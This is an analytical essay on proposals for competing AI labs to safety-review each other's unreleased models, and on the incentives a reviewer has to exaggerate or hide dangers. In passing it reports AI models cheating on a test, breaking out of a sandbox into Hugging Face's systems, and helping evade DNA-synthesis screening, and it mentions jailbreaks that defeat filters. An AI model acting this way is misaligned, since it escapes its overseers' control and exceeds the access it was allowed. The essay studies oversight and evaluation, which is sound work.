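# Rival AI labs as safety reviewers: incentives to exaggerate or hide a competitor's dangers before release

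## How a rival lab's pre-release review would work

In a pre-release review, someone other than the developer tests an AI model before the public can use it. Governments and specialist organisations already do some of this testing. In July 2026 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI lab xAI, proposed that the leading labs review one another's models, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (2026). A rival reviewer, meaning a competing lab, would then test the developer's unreleased model and report on its dangers. The reviewer would have a financial stake in its findings, which raises the question of how far anyone could rely on its report.

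A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. One example is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026. Such models answer expert questions, write software and work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. Much of what makes them useful also makes them risky, and testers look for a fairly settled set of dangers.

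Safety tests check whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes a test of whether three OpenAI models could find a way unaided into a simulated company network where none had been deliberately planted. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes a test of whether an agent can get around the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use to catch hazardous orders. Developers also look for deception and the ability to help build better AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, has separate pages on each.

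Another danger is escape from human control. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, trying to cheat on an internal test, had broken out of a sandbox (a test environment with no direct internet access) and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic later confirmed three similar cases of its own, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

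A finding is a specific claim that a model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. How much it matters to the public depends partly on the developer's safeguards, such as refusals, filters and monitoring, which stop people from using a dangerous ability. Much of the opportunity to slant a review comes from the difference between what a model can do and what its safeguards allow.

### The five steps

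The big labs do not currently test each other's unreleased models. The closest example is SecureBio's review of GPT-6.2 Astra, but SecureBio is an independent evaluator that does not sell a competing model.

The developer first has to give the reviewer access to the model, and the two have to agree on which version and for how long. SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026, 22 days before the release, and tested several versions of the same model. One lacked the separate filters that block dangerous biological requests. Another, which SecureBio calls "railfree", lacked both those filters and the model's own biological refusals. Others had the full safeguards of the public product. Testing without safeguards shows what the model can do, while testing with all of them shows what an ordinary user could get from it. A rival reviewer could exaggerate the danger by testing only a version without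 safeguards and letting readers assume it was the public one, or hide the danger by accepting access too limited to reveal much. The AI Security Institute also tested with the cyber safeguards off, but it warned in its abstract that the results do not reflect public deployment.

The reviewer then chooses its tests and assembles a test harness, the software and set of tasks it uses to examine the model. SecureBio combined biology question sets, long tasks for agents, a measure of refusals, and manual questioning by its virologists. OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full ability, but SecureBio kept control of its methods.

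The choice of tasks can change a review's result even when nobody intends it to. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, published by the American standards agency NIST, describes a joint test by the US and UK AI safety institutes in late 2024. On the American team's 40 public cybersecurity challenges, OpenAI's o1 solved 45%, against 35% for the best older model tested. That gap amounts to four challenges, and NIST warns that smaller differences may be noise. The British team used 47 challenges, most of them private. On those at "apprentice" level, o1 did worse than the best comparison model, solving 36% against 46%. A reviewer that knew in advance how o1 would compare on each set could run only the one that gave the result it wanted.

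The reviewer must then judge the results, which takes discretion even when the final score is a percentage. In some of SecureBio's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra swapped a dangerous genetic sequence for a harmless one but kept helping to evade screening, and a reviewer would have to decide whether that counts as a refusal. SecureBio thinks the swap can lower the direct risk, but that the help could still carry over to harmful sequences. Faults in the test harness raise similar problems. The version of o1 that the two institutes tested had trouble using software tools, so the testers adjusted their prompts and added simple aids to help it recover from errors. They also warned that a version better tuned for tools might score higher. A reviewer could deliberately lower a score by leaving such faults alone, or raise it by counting every half-useful answer as a success.

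The reviewer then writes its report. SecureBio gave OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October and a final report on 13 November, then published a summary on 2 December, about two weeks after the release. Its most consequential finding was that, with the biological filters off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of requests in the screening-evasion test, where earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. Every version with the full safeguards also refused all of them. SecureBio reported both results, but a rival could slant the report without writing anything false by putting the 2.1% in the headline and the full-safeguards result in an appendix, or the other way round.

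The last step is acting on the findings, which can take several forms. OpenAI repaired the fault by supplying an updated version that refused every request in that test even with the filters off, and it released the model four days after the final report. Government involvement has led to harsher outcomes. In June 2026, Forlini reports, the US government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market through export controls, then worked with the company on their security before they became available. The same month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved customers, according to Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*. A rival reviewer might itself call in the government if the developer ignored a problem. It could also bias the outcome by pressing for delay when a repair would be enough,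 or by accepting a repair it had not properly checked.

### Over-reporting and under-reporting

A reviewer over-reports when it reports more danger than its own evidence supports, and under-reports when it reports less. Under-reporting includes keeping silent about dangers and not looking hard for them.

Both definitions compare the report with what the reviewer knows, not with the truth about the model. This matters because tests can go wrong for innocent reasons. If the two institutes had missed o1's trouble with tools, they would have made an honest error by publishing scores that were too low but matched what they saw. A reviewer that exaggerates and turns out to be right by luck has still over-reported, because it made the claim without grounds.

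A reviewer can also under-report by deliberately avoiding a test that would reveal a danger. It then never acquires the evidence that would contradict its mild report, and proving that it held back on purpose is difficult. NIST describes even the o1 findings as preliminary because the teams had limited time and resources, and a rival that had chosen to do little could offer the same explanation.

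Honest disagreement about severity is different, because both sides accept the same facts. Someone could reasonably say that the 2.1% refusal rate hardly matters, since the public product refused every request. SecureBio considers it more serious, because users might get past the filters with a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a safeguard), or the developer might switch the filters off for trusted customers, leaving only the model's own refusals. Neither view involves misreporting as long as the report states the facts. But a rival reviewer could exaggerate and then call the exaggeration a difference of opinion, and an outsider who had only the report would find it hard to tell which it was.

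### Four kinds of reviewer

A rival is one of four possible reviewers, and its weaknesses need setting beside those of the other three.

| Reviewer | Expertise | Access | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model best | Complete | Wants to release its product |
| Rival lab | Builds comparable models | None at present before release | Sells a competing product |
| Independent evaluator | Often deep in one field, such as biology | What the developer grants | Sells no rival model, but may depend on developers for money and access |
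| Government body | Strong on security, some of it classified | Voluntary in the United States | Sells nothing, but answers to politicians |

Most testing starts with the developer. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry-supported non-profit, describes a process in which a lab's internal teams assess the model's capabilities and then its safeguards. Where appropriate, outsiders confirm the results, add independence or supply expertise that the lab lacks. The obvious weakness of starting with the developer is that it is assessing its own model.

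Using independent evaluators removes that conflict of interest, but not all others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that federally funded research centres assess frontier models, partly because they take no money from the developers and so have no stake in the outcome. This implies that evaluators paid by developers do have a stake. An evaluator that hopes to be invited to test a lab's next model also has a reason to stay on good terms with the lab, regardless of who funds the evaluator.

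Government bodies can draw on people whom no company employs, such as the specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, who helped with the cyber tests of o1. But a government has interests of its own. In June 2026 Trump administration officials told the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at what appears to be the same centre, under a new name, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Neither story shows that anybody altered a finding.

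The case for a rival reviewer rests on expertise. Musk argues that an official who is not building frontier models will find it hard to know whether one is fit for release. A competing lab has staff who know how such models fail. It has this expertise because it builds and sells the same kind of model, which also gives it the most direct commercial interest of the three outside reviewers.

### What happens in late 2026

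In the United States, developers preview models to the government voluntarily. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Under the order, agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", early users whom the developer and the government choose together. The order expressly creates no power to license models or to require clearance before release.

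The order's threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only for its knowledge of biology would not count as covered. The order also does not define trusted partners or rule out competing labs. But early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and the order does not give one lab the job of judging another.

How the agencies apply all this is largely secret. In August the White House went over the finished framework with a group of companies, and sources told Axios that it would show the details only to participants (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for key documents and reached an agreement with the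 government in September, but the administration later declined to hand them over, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot check what the government requires of a model or how it responds to a bad result.

The Commerce Department has its own voluntary testing programme, which predates the order. In May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

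The companies share safety information with each other mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*: vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attackers and their methods; and "capabilities of concern", such as help with weapons or offensive hacking. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, by February 2026 the firms had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, under legal arrangements meant to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The Forum also planned to try sharing with frontier labs outside its membership.

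A lab can therefore already warn its competitors about a danger it has found. But as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, Forum members do not share unreleased models with one another, and OpenAI and Anthropic used models that were already public when they tested each other's in 2025. A rival review would require the developer to give a competitor working access to an unreleased model, which the Forum's agreement does not cover.

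## What the proposals for rival review assume about competitors' motives

A competing lab has the skill to examine a frontier model, but the people who have proposed rival review have said little about whether it would use that skill honestly. Musk's plan is the most detailed, and it relies mainly on competition between labs. "The competitors can keep each other honest," he said in his July 2026 interview.

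### Musk's plan, in July and in September

In July Musk suggested that the leading labs could immediately start holding a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security, and giving their competitors a week or two with each new model before releasing it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that, under the proposal, the government would act only if a company flagged a problem that the developer was not working to fix.

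Musk was building on a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, had just made for the US government to set up a self-regulatory body through which the industry would test its own models. According to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, Musk wanted to extend the effort to China. Chinese and American labs would inspect each other's models, and reviewers would flag risks to both the US and Chinese governments.

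Accounts of the interview differ on how many labs have to object before a government steps in. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes one company raising a problem, but in Il Foglio's *Elon Musk's version* (2026), an AI-written summary, several companies must consider the system dangerous. If one objection is enough, a lab with a grudge can bring in the government on its own, but if several are needed, a lab that is alone in spotting a real danger may be unable to.

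Musk returned to the idea in mid-September, speaking by video link to the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that this time he named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, along with several leading Chinese companies. A developer would have competitors "grading your homework and raising the alarm if they see concerns" instead of assessing its own work.

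Abdullahi describes a shared test harness that the companies would run on one another's systems. But in the partial Chinese transcript in 李's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, Musk wants each company to run its own safety tools on the others' models. 李's version fits Musk's reasoning better. He argued that developers stop seeing their own mistakes, much as writers miss errors in their own drafts, and that a model tuned to familiar tests may learn to pass them without becoming safer. Several sets of unfamiliar tests would help with both problems.

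Those are good reasons to bring in an outsider, but not specifically a rival, because an independent evaluator with its own tests would also have fresh eyes. In Musk's view, rivals also have a motive to find fault. According to cnyes' *馬斯克:AI浪潮無法阻擋*, a loosely reworded transcript of the July interview, he reasons that commercial rivalry gives each firm an incentive to keep the others honest.

### How the other labs responded

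The leaders of the other labs mostly backed different kinds of outside reviewer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Musk himself had already praised Hassabis's plan. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems. Third parties could in principle include competitors, but the labs' next steps did not involve them.

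In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to install outside evaluators in the company's offices. They could publish their key findings without Anthropic's editorial control (Ough, *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, 2026). Altman called this a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same (Huamani and Chan, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Musk also expressed support within hours, but later clarified that he agreed with Amodei about the danger and was not endorsing his whole programme, according to 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026).

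That same week, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The talks had begun earlier, and *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces them to Hassabis's essay. Neither the standards body nor the embedded evaluators would require a lab to give its unreleased model to a competitor. No other lab's leader accepts or rejects Musk's plan in these reports.

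On the related question of slowing AI development, Fortune (2026) reported in July that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify any slowdown, because a company that slowed down alone might lose ground to less cautious rivals. This suggests some wariness among the labs, since they would have less need of a neutral party if they trusted one another's word.

### Two other proposals

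Almost a year before Musk's interview, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba called for labs to test rivals' models. The occasion was the August 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic briefly opened their models to each other. In remarks to TechCrunch, summarised in OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, he asked how labs could agree on common safety practices "despite the billions of dollars invested" and their competition for staff and customers.

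Zaremba's word "despite" implies that competition is something the labs have to overcome, whereas Musk treats it as the reason the review would work. Both could be partly right, since competition might make a lab reluctant to open its own model to rivals and eager to criticise theirs. But Zaremba's remarks give no reason to expect the labs to maintain goodwill when a finding is worth a lot of money to one of them.

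A 2026 proposal called internal model transparency goes further than either. Once a lab started using a model internally, it would also have to serve it to researchers at other labs. The main aim is to slow the race to automate AI research. If every competitor can use a lab's best research model, the lab gains less of a lead by building one, and so has less reason to rush.

Safety testing is a real but secondary benefit of this scheme. OpenAI used the model that led the Hugging Face intrusion only for internal research, so a review in the two weeks before a public release would not have covered it. Safety teams at Anthropic or Google DeepMind might have found the problem if they had already had access. The proposal also allows access for trusted outside investigators.

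The proposal acknowledges that a lab might give its competitors a weakened version of the model or charge them absurdly high prices, and that the scheme would probably speed up AI progress in the short term by helping the labs that are behind. It does not discuss whether a competitor would report its findings honestly. The scheme also creates a new reason to stay silent, because a lab that relied on a rival's model for its own research might lose a valuable tool by reporting that the model was dangerous.

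### Would rivalry make a reviewer diligent?

Musk's assumption is partly plausible. A lab can gain from finding a serious flaw in a competitor's product, and its staff know where to look.

But a review takes time and skilled labour. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all released new models in the month before the July interview. If each had reviewed one model from each of the other three, that would have meant twelve reviews in about a month, with every lab doing three around the time of its own launch. A lab seems very unlikely to put its best people on a competitor's model at that point. Each reviewer could also leave the work to the others, since all the developer's competitors benefit when one of them exposes a flaw, but the lab that found it had to put in the time and labour.

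The time limit makes this worse, and strong motivation would not make up for it. Musk would give a competitor one or two weeks, apparently to look for every kind of danger. SecureBio looked only at biology, and it took 18 days from receiving access to GPT-6.2 Astra to delivering its final report.

Reviewers' findings also depend on the access they get. In the September version, as 李 describes it, reviewers would work through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. This is enough for many tests, but the developer decides which version of the model they test. SecureBio found the 2.1% refusal rate only because OpenAI had supplied a version without the biological filters, and Musk has not said whether competitors would get one. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution made a similar complaint about Amodei's embedded evaluators. She told Huamani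 and Chan that such auditing would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies settle and publish their commitments.

Rivalry would probably make some reviewers work harder, especially when they suspected a flaw they could easily expose, but it would not guarantee a thorough search.

### Is a diligent reviewer also a truthful one?

Musk argues that competitors will keep each other honest, by which he means honest as developers. The weakest point in his argument is that the same motive can make a reviewer dishonest. A lab that wants to find something damaging in a rival's model will still want to if its review finds little, and it may exaggerate what it did find.

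Courts deal with a similar motive. A lawyer has every reason to search for holes in the other side's case and often finds real ones, but a judge decides the case under rules of evidence, and an opposing lawyer can answer. Musk's plan relies on reviewers with the same motive but includes very few of these safeguards. In the published accounts, he does not say what should happen to a lab that over-reports or under-reports a rival's dangers, or who would decide that it had.

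His remarks on whether to believe safety warnings do not fill the gap. According to 李's transcript, he said that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI describe their own models as very dangerous, and that we should believe them. That may be sensible when the warning is about a company's own product, although one speaker on stage found it odd that labs warn of human extinction while selling shares (澎湃新闻 attributes this remark to Musk, while 李 attributes it to the interviewer). It is much less sensible when the warning is about a competitor's product, because the competitor will lose the sales.

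Personal hostility is another problem. Musk fought Altman in court over the history of OpenAI and lost, and Ough calls him "a bitter critic" of Altman. Musk said in July that the two of them might need to "set aside our personal differences for the good of the world". That might get them to talk, but it gives OpenAI little reason to trust a report on its next model from a company that Musk controls.

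Critics have mostly addressed other plans, but some of their arguments also apply to rival review. Il Foglio, which is broadly sympathetic to Musk, calls his proposal "debatable" because it has competitors do the initial scrutiny. An August 2026 opinion article in Fortune argues for licensed verification organisations outside the labs, because the incentives are too important to leave the job to those with the most at stake. The article is about developers assessing themselves, but a direct competitor also has a great deal at stake.

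Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI lab Cohere, worries, unlike most, that the biggest labs want the same thing on some questions, whereas Musk assumes that the labs' interests conflict. In response to Amodei's essay, which asked for waivers from antitrust law, Gomez objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies". If he is right, the biggest labs could review one another leniently and smaller companies strictly, and competition would not expose them because the labs best placed to notice would all be taking part.

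### Could anyone else recognise a false alarm?

A dishonest reviewer would do less harm if other people could check its claims. According to 李, Musk proposed making the safety-testing tools open source. A developer accused of releasing a dangerous model could then run the same test itself, and so could anyone else with access to the model.

Having a second team repeat a test would work well for some findings, such as a reviewer's report that a model broke into a simulated network. It is less useful when the dispute is about what the result means, as it could be with SecureBio's 2.1% figure.

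Open tools also bring back a problem Musk wanted to solve. He worries that developers tune their models to known tests, and publishing every reviewer's tests would give them more to tune to. Keeping the tests secret would prevent this, but outsiders could not easily check the findings. Reviewers could publish the tests after the review, though they would then need new ones for the next model. Musk does not appear to have addressed this trade-off.

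Requiring several labs to agree, as in Il Foglio's account, would filter out some false alarms, because one lab's exaggeration would not be enough. But agreement between competitors is weaker evidence than agreement between evaluators with no product to sell, because every competitor may gain from delaying the release.

None of this helps with a false all-clear. Other people can at least test the specific claim in an alarm, but if a reviewer stays silent, they cannot tell from that alone whether it searched and found nothing, barely searched, or found something and kept quiet.

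### Can the government settle the dispute?

Musk thinks that officials lack the expertise to review models, but he would bring in the government when a developer will not deal with a problem that its competitors have flagged. Those are likely to be the hardest cases. A developer will usually fix a problem if it accepts the finding, but one that refuses may well say that the finding is wrong or trivial, and officials would then have to decide who is right.

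There are two ways to make the plan consistent. The government could enforce whatever the reviewing labs concluded, which would require little expertise but would put the power of the state behind a biased group of competitors. Or officials could answer a narrower question, such as whether the developer had fixed a specific fault. That is easier than judging a whole model, though somebody still has to test the repair.

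Musk may also be too pessimistic about officials. A government with specialists like those who helped test o1 could settle many disputes about hacking. But such a government could also do more of the reviewing itself, which weakens his case for rivals.

If labs sent warnings to both Washington and Beijing, each government would have to judge whether a foreign lab's warning about a domestic model was a technical concern or an attempt to hold back a domestic company. Musk has not said what would happen if the two governments disagreed. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* that experts thought a sweeping AI deal unlikely at the following week's meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. According to 李, Musk thinks the companies can begin without waiting for any international body.

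### The copying objection

At the summit, Musk answered only one doubt about competitors' motives, which was about theft. His interviewer asked whether companies might use the tests to extract information from one another, or even steal innovations. According to 李's transcript, Musk replied that the testing tools would leave a record of everything done with them. The logs should make it easy to see if a reviewer tried to steal intellectual property or distil the model, which means training its own model on the tested model's answers.

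Logs would probably reveal the crudest copying. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, usually takes a large number of them, so a reviewer that asked for far more than its tests required would stand out. Smaller-scale copying is harder to spot, because a thorough safety review also involves many varied and difficult questions. Logs also wouldn't show what the reviewer's staff had learned. After two weeks, they might know where the new model was strong and which of their own research plans to drop.

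The labs take seriously the risk that rivals will benefit from access to their models. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models because OpenAI's staff were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shortly before the launch of GPT-5. Internal model transparency accepts this risk, since the scheme is meant to let competitors benefit from one another's best models. A lab that had spent billions on its lead would be unlikely to volunteer.

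A developer could also gain information from its competitors, because complete logs would show it their private tests and it could train its next model to pass them. Musk presented logs only as protection against copying, but they could also help show whether a reviewer had run the tests it claimed.

### The comparison with film ratings

Musk also argued that this kind of arrangement already works in the film and video game industries. In 李's account, he pointed to the ratings system of the Motion Picture Association, the trade body of the big American studios. The film industry faced pressure for government censorship and set up its own ratings, which reduced the need for the state to intervene.

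Film ratings are a fair example of an industry regulating itself, but the studios do not rate one another's films. The association's ratings come from a board of parents who are not studio employees, though studio executives have sat with cinema representatives on the separate board that hears appeals. The American video-game ratings board also uses its own raters rather than rival publishers.

The comparison therefore supports something closer to Hassabis's plan, in which an industry sets up a separate body to do the judging. Film ratings are also much easier to check, because any parent can watch a released film and decide whether its rating was reasonable. Very few people could tell whether a report on a model's ability to help make a biological weapon was fair.

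## What a reviewer gains by exaggerating a rival's dangers

If few outsiders can tell whether a safety report is fair, it matters a lot how much the reviewer could gain from an unfair one. Exaggerating a competitor's dangers can benefit the reviewer in several ways, which don't all require the same kind of exaggeration.

### A delayed release

The simplest gain is time. If the reviewer reports a serious danger and the developer or the government holds the model back, customers who would have switched to it keep paying for the reviewer's product.

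Suppose a reviewer would lose $50 million a week in sales once the developer's new model came out. A false alarm that delayed the launch by four weeks would be worth $200 million to the reviewer, before the cost of serving those customers. If an honest report would have led to a one-week delay for repairs, the reviewer would gain only the other three weeks of sales by exaggerating, or $150 million.

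A trailing lab gains more from a delay than a leading one. If the reviewer in the example had a better model than the one it was reviewing, few of its customers would leave. It might lose only $5 million a week, so the same four-week delay would be worth $20 million. A trailing lab's customers have a reason to switch as soon as the new model appears. The lab may also be close to finishing a stronger model of its own, and four extra weeks could let it launch first and keep those customers for good. The incentive depends on where the reviewer would stand after the release, so today's leader has the same temptation if the model under review is about to overtake it.

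A false alarm can cause a delay even if no government acts on it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the safety policy it published in April 2025, requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and during development too for one with "Critical" capability. A rival that persuaded OpenAI that its model had reached either level would slow OpenAI down through the company's own rules.

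A reviewer could profit from a false finding that leads a rival to take expensive safety measures. OpenAI took such measures in August 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion and early signs that its Astra model might be Critical for hacking. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its new monitoring also used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models did. In this case, OpenAI acted on its own evidence.

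### Customers and investors

A frightening report might also put customers off the developer's model permanently. Williams, Dreksler and their co-authors at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit, point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) that a reputation for safety can bring a lab customers, partnerships and staff. A reviewer can improve its relative reputation by damaging a rival's. If it is raising money at the time, investors who fear a delay to the rival's launch may also prefer to invest in the reviewer.

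A reviewer that exaggerates a rival's dangers probably gains less from winning over safety-minded customers than from delaying the rival's release. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk in February 2025 that a model's strength accounts for about 80 to 90% of how much it matters as a competitor. This is one seller's estimate, but it suggests that few customers choose mainly on safety.

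A warning can even advertise the rival's model. Security companies that read that a model can break into well-defended networks learn that it is very good at their job. When Amodei criticised the safety of a Chinese rival in that interview, one Chinese commentator observed that many X users thought he was accidentally promoting it, and that many people already found Anthropic's own model too restrictive. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek, and a Procurement IP Manifesto* translated the comment.

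A reviewer that wanted to scare off a rival's customers would do better to exaggerate a model's tendency to deceive users or damage their files than to exaggerate its power, which would be more useful for alarming a government.

### A bargaining chip

Under Musk's plan, each lab would review its competitors' models and submit its own to them for review. A lab could exaggerate a danger in its draft report, then offer to soften the finding if the developer promised to review the lab's next model leniently. The lab might not need to state the offer, since both sides would know that the developer would later be reviewing the lab's model.

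The draft stage gives the labs time to bargain. In SecureBio's review of GPT-6.2 Astra, two weeks passed between the preliminary findings and the final report. An independent evaluator can use that time to correct mistakes, but two competitors could also use it to strike a deal. The exaggeration would then never appear in the published report, so outsiders couldn't check it. A reviewing lab has less leverage when several others review the same model, because it can soften only its own report.

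### Weaker safeguards at home

Some labs could also use a rival's dangers as grounds for relaxing their own safeguards. Their safety policies include a competitor clause, which lets them do this if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. The argument for such clauses is based on marginal risk, the difference a model makes to the total risk given what is already available. By this argument, if a terrorist can already get help from one unprotected model, strict safeguards on a second do little good.

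OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. It applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires, but only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back up its claim.

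A rival review could supply the confirmation. If OpenAI's testers examined a competitor's model and reported that it was highly dangerous and poorly protected, OpenAI's leadership could cite their report as grounds for relaxing its own safeguards. Because the clause covers systems that a competitor has only developed, the model might not need to be on sale. Understating the competitor's safeguards would make the clause easier to invoke and lower the standard that OpenAI had to beat.

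OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but it was still using it in September, when it rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI doesn't seem eager to use the clause. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, reached the frontier in July 2026, and OpenAI added safeguards to its own research in August.

When Google DeepMind decides whether it has reduced the risk of misuse enough to release a model, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers have protected them. If similar models have few protections, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The company also weighs other considerations, but the passage does not require it to announce that it has relied on this one or to keep its protections stronger than the weaker competitor's.

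Anthropic has replaced the clause that Williams and colleagues quote. In the May 2025 version, the company wrote that if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic instead sets out some protections that it plans to maintain regardless of other companies, and makes further promises that depend on what its competitors do.

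Two of those promises could require Anthropic to delay its own work. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic will delay as needed if it has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the catastrophic risks, Anthropic will also delay until it can match their protection.

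The word "all" gives a reviewer at Anthropic an unusual incentive to find fault with a competitor. If Anthropic's testers concluded that just one of these competitors could not make a strong safety case, the second promise would not apply. They would hardly need to exaggerate, because a report that raised doubts would leave Anthropic without the strong evidence that the promise requires. A favourable report could bring Anthropic closer to having to delay its own models. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it would make that decision itself.

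This is a looser commitment than Anthropic once made. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy has no gate before release. If he is right, Anthropic would not need a dangerous competitor to justify releasing a risky model, though pointing to one might make the decision easier to defend.

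A reviewer may find it hard to benefit from both a delay and a competitor clause. If its warning keeps the rival's model off the market, criminals cannot use that model, so the reviewer cannot argue that the danger is already out there. The clause is most useful when the rival releases the model despite the warning.

### Why a competitor's model is hard to judge

Williams and colleagues examined these clauses in October 2025, when thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. They found that at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, openly or by implication, to their competitors' models. They thought this was an odd way to set a safety standard, and found it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it reduce its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

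To use such a clause responsibly, a company must establish that the other model is dangerous enough, that its safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards would not add much to the total risk. Williams and colleagues think all of this is very difficult. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined whether the model needed them. A competitor's published test results may be incomplete or exaggerated. Its safeguards are even harder to judge, because it may keep some of them secret and others may not show in the model's behaviour.

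Even a correct assessment of the competitor would not settle the last point. Bad actors might not know that the riskier model exists, or might find switching to it awkward. They might also get more from two poorly protected models than from either alone. Some harms, such as those from bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, so a second careless company adds victims even if the first was just as careless. The brief gives the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. Two such models could double the risk (to 1.99%, if the two chances are independent).

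The brief also warns of a race to the bottom, in which one careless company prompts the rest to cut their safeguards to keep up. This could also happen more slowly, if each company makes a small cut that looks harmless and nobody tracks the total.

Rival review would solve part of this problem, since a reviewer with access to the model would not have to rely on press releases. But Williams and colleagues also expect companies to overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors', and they think competitive pressure could make this worse. An honest reviewer would then tend to err in the same direction as a dishonest one, and under a competitor clause both errors could save the reviewer money.

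### Rules that burden a rival's way of releasing models

A warning can also lead to rules that burden the rival more than the reviewer. Amodei described part of this mechanism to ChinaTalk in 2025, saying that if one company looks much more responsible than the others, regulators have more reason to go after the rest. He was arguing for setting a good example, but a company can also look more responsible by making its competitors look worse.

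The clearest recent example concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make a model work. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from closed models, which customers can use only through the companies' own services or their partners'. In July 2026 both were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

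Some possible rules would burden open-weight developers more than closed labs. If a law required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model from its users, a closed lab could comply by switching off access, but an open-weight developer could not, because it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said that greater scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which the largest companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, worried that researchers would lose access to Chinese models they can study and modify freely.

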